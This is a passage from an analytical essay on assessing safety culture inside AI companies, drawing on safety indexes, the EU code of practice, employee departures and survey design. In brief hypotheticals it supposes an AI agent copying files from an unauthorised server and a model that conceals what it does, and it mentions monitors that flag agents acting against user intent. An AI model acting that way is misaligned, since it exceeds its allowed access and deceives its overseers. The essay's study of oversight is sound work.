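Stelling and colleagues state that they scored written commitments. A company may be more careful than its framework suggests, or it may break its promises. For example, xAI had committed in its framework to sharing its models' test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. Frameworks also change. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 version, which the company replaced in February 2026.

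In Schein's terms, a safety framework records espoused values, or how a company would like to be and to appear. Presumably a small group writes it, and engineers elsewhere in the company may never have read it. None of the 65 criteria measures anything below company level. NVIDIA got credit for promising to interview its engineers. Those interviews might reveal differences between teams, but outsiders don't know what the engineers said.

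### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to assess what AI companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Anthropic did best with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute publishes only the experts' average grades, so readers can't tell how far the experts agreed.

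Of the index's 37 indicators, the closest to safety climate is "reporting culture", which covers whether employees feel they can safely report concerns. The institute's standard of best practice is at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of a company's staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The institute's evidence on this indicator includes no such survey for any of the nine companies.

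A company could meet that standard even if some of its teams were in a very bad state. Suppose it has 1,000 employees, 200 of them in safety teams. If 80% of the other employees agree with the statement but only 30% of the safety staff do, overall agreement is exactly 70%. The company would pass even though most of the people whose job is to find problems are afraid to report them.

Without surveys, the institute relies on publicly reported cases, which can come from almost anywhere in a company. Its entry for Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops its most advanced models, includes an engineer who says Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. But the entry also includes a sales employee in London, whose whistleblowing claim a judge dismissed, and a former director at Google Cloud. A sales office may have a quite different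 climate from a research laboratory, so we can learn little from the last two cases about what happens when a researcher at Google DeepMind finds something alarming in a test.

The institute found no public reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and no recent ones at Anthropic. In each case, this could mean that staff can speak freely or that nobody has dared to complain in public.

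The index also includes a survey, but the institute sent it to companies, not their employees. Five of the nine companies answered its 35 questions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. A company's answer is useful for facts such as whether a whistleblowing policy covers contractors, but it can't show how contractors feel about using the policy. In the American hospital surveys, senior managers saw fewer problems than front-line staff did. A person who answers for a whole company also worries that the answer will affect the company's grade.

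The institute used the companies' answers and public documents to rate their whistleblowing policies on 29 features. OpenAI averaged 5.4 out of 10 and xAI 1.0. Stelling and colleagues had scored xAI higher for speaking up, at 75% compared with 25% for OpenAI. The difference probably arises because Stelling and colleagues read only the safety frameworks, while the institute also read codes of conduct and separate whistleblowing policies. Since two careful evaluations of documents ranked the companies in opposite orders, neither is a safe guide to what their employees experience.

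Every company scored 0 for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works, for example by tracking the outcome of each report and whether the person who made it was satisfied. The institute gave 0 wherever it had no information, so some companies may have such figures but keep them private.

Some survey questions concerned parts of a company. The institute asked companies to name their technical safety teams, describe each team's work and estimate how many technical staff it had. Z.ai reported a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of research but gave no numbers. The institute didn't ask whether these teams and the product teams saw safety in the same way.

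Google told the institute that it had fully implemented every policy, process and safeguard in its framework, which implies that the same rules apply throughout the company. An auditor could test this by visiting several teams, but confirming it would not show that the teams shared a culture. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue" factors such as safety culture.

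### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter agree to promote a healthy risk culture, and the code gives examples of one.

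The code's examples, as summarised by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, include leaders who set the right tone, incentives and independence that discourage staff from taking excessive risks, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers respond to. The independence is also meant to help staff assess risks without bias. This implies that the people who assess a model should be able to disagree with those who built it, so the code doesn't require agreement about everything.

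The code also gives the example of anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so, and are familiar with the company's framework. This comes closer to measuring safety climate than anything in the other two assessments, apart from the Future of Life Institute's 70% standard. But it's an example rather than a fixed requirement. It sets no minimum score and doesn't mention separate results for each team, so the company with the frightened safety staff could probably claim to meet it.

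A company could also run such a survey without telling the public. The code's publication rules cover summaries of safety frameworks and model reports. Some AI developers may therefore already know how their teams differ.

### People who leave

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had helped lead the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

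Leike referred to safety culture in the singular, but he was partly complaining about differences inside the company. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Computing power is a working condition, like the number of nurses on a ward, so a shortage doesn't prove that other teams had different values. It is still decent evidence about managers' priorities, since somebody had to decide which team went short.

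A statement like Leike's can reveal specific facts that outsiders would otherwise never hear, and he was in a good position to know them. It can't show how many of his colleagues agreed, because people choose for themselves whether to resign in public. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 1,000 product staff, and 10% of each group think the company is reckless. If one in five of the worried safety researchers says so in public, but only one in a hundred of the worried product staff does, the public will hear from two safety researchers and one member of the product staff. The worry will seem far more common among the safety researchers, although it is equally common in both groups.

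The bias could also run the other way. Worried people may quietly leave the product teams or never apply to join them. Those who remain would then have a better opinion of the company's safety, and their teams would look united.

Some former employees can't speak freely about the company they worked for. The Future of Life Institute reports that an arbitrator barred a former Meta policy director from promoting her memoir or criticising the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta maintains that she violated an agreement she signed when she left. A dispute over similar agreements at OpenAI became public in 2024, when former staff objected to terms that could have made them lose their shares in the company. OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms. Anthropic publicly renounced such clauses in its severance agreements the same year. If companies differ in how freely former employees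 can talk, the number of public complaints is a poor way to compare their safety cultures.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about risks. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that employees could already raise concerns through channels such as an anonymous hotline.

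A letter signed by several employees is better evidence than one resignation because the signatories have to agree on the text. But it leaves out employees who disagree, since they don't sign. To learn about a company's teams from the letter, a reader would need to know how many people in each team had the chance to sign and how many did. Even then, someone who agreed with the letter might not have signed because they were worried about their work visa.

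### When a safety team closes

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team around the time Leike left and said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's stated purpose of making advanced AI benefit everyone. OpenAI described that closure as part of routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

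These safety team closures are easier to verify than anyone's opinion of the culture, but it's hard to tell how they affected it. Members of a disbanded team may spread their habits to the teams they join. Or each may end up as the only person on a product team who wants more testing, and stop asking for it after several refusals. Either outcome could make the company more uniform. Researchers would have to follow the members to their new teams to find out which had happened.

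OpenAI still has people working on safety. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, it listed eight subteams and projects, including one on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack. Without staff numbers, we can't tell whether this work grew or shrank after the closures.

News about team closures is also skewed towards certain companies, because closing a safety team can attract headlines only if the company had set one up, named it and told people about it. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so xAI may have had little to close. A lack of such headlines about xAI would therefore not show that its safety culture was more stable than that of companies that closed teams.

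### What staff tell interviewers

Interviewers can reach people who would never resign in protest. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concern about safety among workers at leading AI companies. A co-author of the report told Perrigo that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". Even if that is true, it doesn't establish what share of workers are very worried, or whether they all work in the same few teams.

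Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues came closer to the question of teams in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into AI product development. These workers struggled to get colleagues who were preparing product launches to prioritise ethics. They found it hard to show results in companies that reward measurable outcomes, and they lost knowledge and contacts in frequent reorganisations. They also took personal risks when they raised problems.

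Their accounts suggest that ethics staff and product staff in the same company have different priorities. However, the study's participants were mainly on the ethics side. Product managers might have described the same meetings differently, perhaps as last-minute requests for vague changes. People whose job is to change how others work are also the most likely to notice resistance. A researcher would have to ask both groups the same questions to measure the difference between them.

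*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Meta that also seems to involve two groups. Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified in 2021 that the company had systematically ignored its own researchers when they found that Instagram could harm teenage girls' mental health. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said such accusations painted a false picture of the company. Kroll and colleagues use the case to illustrate a culture of "no bad news", and add that Meta's chief operating officer had named her conference room "Only Good News".

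But researchers at Meta looked for bad news, found it and wrote it down. If Haugen's account is right, they had the habits that Kroll and colleagues want, and the failure came when their findings reached people who didn't act on them. Something similar happened to the engineers' request for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing. Saying that Meta as a whole had a "no bad news" culture leaves out these researchers.

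### What an incident report could reveal

When something goes wrong, an investigator can question everyone involved, including people who would never have come forward. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, copies files from a server it wasn't authorised to use. The investigator could learn a lot about the organisation by finding out which team or contractor set up the task, who heard about the problem and how soon, and what changed afterwards. If a contractor had noticed something odd but didn't know whom to tell, the company would learn that its reporting channels don't reach everybody.

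Under the European code, a company's report on a serious incident must cover the harm, the model involved, the chain of events and the company's response. It must also analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. It doesn't have to identify which team was responsible or who had raised concerns beforehand. A company could probably comply by describing thoroughly what the model did and adding a few lines about its own staff. The reports go to the authorities, so the public may never see them.

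A company that investigates itself also chooses the questions. An engineer may be reluctant to tell an internal inquiry that a manager ignored a warning, and lawyers will read whatever the company publishes.

Comparing AI teams by their number of reported incidents would be a mistake, because staff may leave many incidents unreported, as they did in the Irish intensive care unit. A team with many reports might be careless, or it might be the only one that reports its incidents.

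Automatic records could help, because they don't depend on staff choosing to report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses an AI system to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The system raises an alert when an agent's actions may go against the user's intentions or break the company's security rules. OpenAI could compare how quickly teams respond to these alerts. This would be fairer than comparing the number of alerts, which depends on how much each team uses agents and what for.

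### How to survey an AI developer by team

An AI developer that wants to know whether safety culture differs between its teams could ask the people in them. The method would be much the same as for hospital wards or university research groups, though some difficulties are specific to AI developers.

The first decision is whom to include. A survey of permanent research staff would miss many people who see problems.

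| Group | What its members may notice | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research teams | A model behaving strangely during training | Membership changes with each project |
| Product teams | Pressure to release on time | They may never see the results of safety tests |
| Security teams | Attempts to steal a model or misuse access to it | They may take "safety" to mean security |
| Safety teams | What tests find and how managers respond | A small team is easy to identify |
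| Contractors, including outside testers | Whether anybody answers their warnings | They may fear losing the contract |
| Senior managers | Whether warnings reach them | They may know only what others choose to pass on |

Leaving out contractors could change whether a company meets the Future of Life Institute's standard. Suppose the company where 700 of 1,000 employees felt able to raise safety concerns also has 500 contractors, and only 40% of them feel the same. Then 900 of 1,500 people, or 60%, feel able to raise concerns, which is below the standard. The Los Alamos assessment included subcontractors, and one of them was the most negative group on most of the statements.

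The survey would have to define safety, because people in AI disagree about which dangers matter. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on how they prepare for AI systems that might escape human control. Kroll and colleagues reject concern about such speculative future systems when it draws attention away from harms that existing systems cause. People from both camps at the same company could agree that "my team takes safety seriously" and mean different things. The survey should have separate questions about, for example, harm to users, criminal misuse, theft of a model and loss of control over it.

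A survey should also ask about the team and the company separately, as Zohar and Luria did when they asked workers about their supervisor and top management in different statements. For example, "My team would delay a release to investigate a worrying test result" is about the team, while "Senior managers would support us if we did" is about the company. Differences between teams on the first statement are more likely to show that the teams have different climates, because differences on the second may only mean that some teams know more about senior managers than others.

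A few questions should be about warnings that pass from one team to another, since neither kind of statement covers them. Each team might be happy with its own climate and still think that the other never listens. A safety researcher could say whether the product team usually explains what it did about a test result, and the product team could say whether results usually arrive in time to be useful.

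Even with good questions, people's answers will reflect differences in what they have seen. A safety team, for example, may give low scores because it spends all day looking for faults. The survey could therefore also present everyone with the same case, in which an inconclusive test two days before a release suggests that the model sometimes conceals what it is doing. Respondents would then say whether the release should go ahead.

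### Team size, agreement and anonymity

The number of people needed for a dependable team average depends on ICC(1), the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams. Nobody has published an ICC(1) for an AI developer, so the table uses three plausible values. The middle value is close to the combined share for departments and wards at Akershus.

| Share of variation between teams | Answers per team for a reliability of 0.70 |
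|---|---|
| 5% | 45 |
| 14% | 15 |
| 25% | 7 |

A team of eight therefore can't have a dependable score unless teams differ a lot. Asking several questions about each subject helps somewhat, because it reduces the noise in each person's answers. The company could also combine similar small teams, but it would miss any differences between them.

The survey also needs enough teams. With ten respondents in each of ten teams and a true share of 14%, the usual margin of error would run from zero to about a third, so the survey might well miss a real difference. With 40 such teams, the margin would run from about 5% to 23%.

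The company should calculate how closely each team's members agree as well as their average answer, because a product team that has just taken in people from a disbanded safety team might split into factions. It should also group the answers by profession and rank.

Many surveys protect anonymity by hiding the results of very small groups, but a manager may be able to work them out by subtraction. For example, if a department of 12 has two teams and averages 3.5, its scores total 42. If the larger team of eight averages 4.0, its scores total 32. The hidden team's four scores must then total 10, an average of 2.5.

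The more closely a team's members agree, the less anonymity the team's average gives them. If the average on a question is 1.0, the lowest possible score, everybody answered 1, and their manager also knows what each of them thinks. This is particularly awkward for a small safety team whose members all distrust the management.

An outside organisation should therefore collect and keep the answers, so that nobody in the company sees an individual's form. Managers could get results in broad bands, and only for groups above a minimum size that applies to every possible combination of results. The company could publish, without naming the teams, how many there were, how much they differed, how closely their members agreed and how many fell below a minimum score set in advance. This would show whether every team reached the minimum score without identifying the team that came last.

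The company should also publish the response rate for each large group. Readers can see that five companies answered the Future of Life Institute and four did not, and can allow for that. They would also need to know if 90% of product staff answered an internal survey but only 30% of contractors did.

Survey answers may also depend on timing, because people may be exhausted and annoyed in the week before a big release and proud of the result a month later. Teams also merge and close, so next year's survey may not have the same teams to compare. The company could ask people which team they belonged to at the last survey, and track both groups that moved together and groups that stayed put.

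Ideally, several companies would ask their staff the same questions. Each could then check whether the answers its staff agree on are particular to that company or common across AI companies. Companies may not want their scores compared, but an outside body could publish the comparison without naming them.

### Why a company can't install a safety culture

A manager who gets the results will probably want to fix the lowest-scoring teams. In July 2026, Kroll and colleagues warned against treating safety culture as a ready-made solution. They cite Silbey's complaint that engineers tend to think of culture as a kind of technology, "like an operating system to be installed". In their view, a culture grows out of a group's history and who has power over whom. It affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but people still have to carry them out.

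A company could give every team the reporting form and training course used by its most open team. But if that team is open because its leader once delayed a launch when a junior engineer objected, the form and course won't reproduce that openness in other teams, where people will remember what their own leaders did.

The same problem arises when a company appoints an official critic. Kroll and colleagues recommend having people look for the worst that could happen, but cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect because the others treated the criticism as a formality. They argue that a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions, without which the company only appears to be examining itself.

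Kroll and colleagues accept that training can help a team, for example by getting people past barriers of rank, so they are not arguing for doing nothing. Zohar's experiment with weekly feedback to supervisors also suggests that a fairly simple measure can work. Nobody seems to have published results from anything comparable at an AI developer. Kroll and colleagues argue mostly from disasters in other industries, and some of their claims about "big tech" are broader than their examples can support.

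Their most practical suggestion is that an organisation should decide beforehand which concerns will settle a decision, so that people don't have to argue about it each time. For instance, a developer could agree to delay a release if the safety team reports a certain test result, whatever the product team thinks of it. The two teams could still disagree about how dangerous the model is. A survey could then show whether each team believes the release really would be delayed.
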